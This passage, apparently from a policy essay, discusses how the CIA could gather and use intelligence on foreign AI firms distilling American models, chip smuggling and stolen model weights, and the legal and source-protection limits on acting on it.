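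By law, the CIA must do most of its work outside the United States, where much of the missing evidence is. The same memorandum tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. A source at Alibaba or Moonshot, which Ellis would presumably consider legitimate targets, might know how much worse the company's models would be without answers from American models, and whether officials in Beijing direct the campaigns or merely know about them. Other sources could identify the brokers who move chips through third countries. The most valuable report would be that a foreign intelligence service already has the weights of an American model, because the company that lost them might not know.

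Using such a report is harder. Defendants in an American court can generally see the evidence against them, so prosecutors may have to leave out anything that would expose a CIA source. The Commerce Department has more freedom because it can use classified information to add a company to the Entity List. The CIA could also have the FBI warn an AI developer that a foreign service is interested in one of its engineers, without saying how it knows. Even that can endanger the source, because the foreign service may start looking for the person who talked if the company suddenly changes its passwords or suspends the engineer. The CIA would have to weigh protecting the company's secrets against keeping its source safe.
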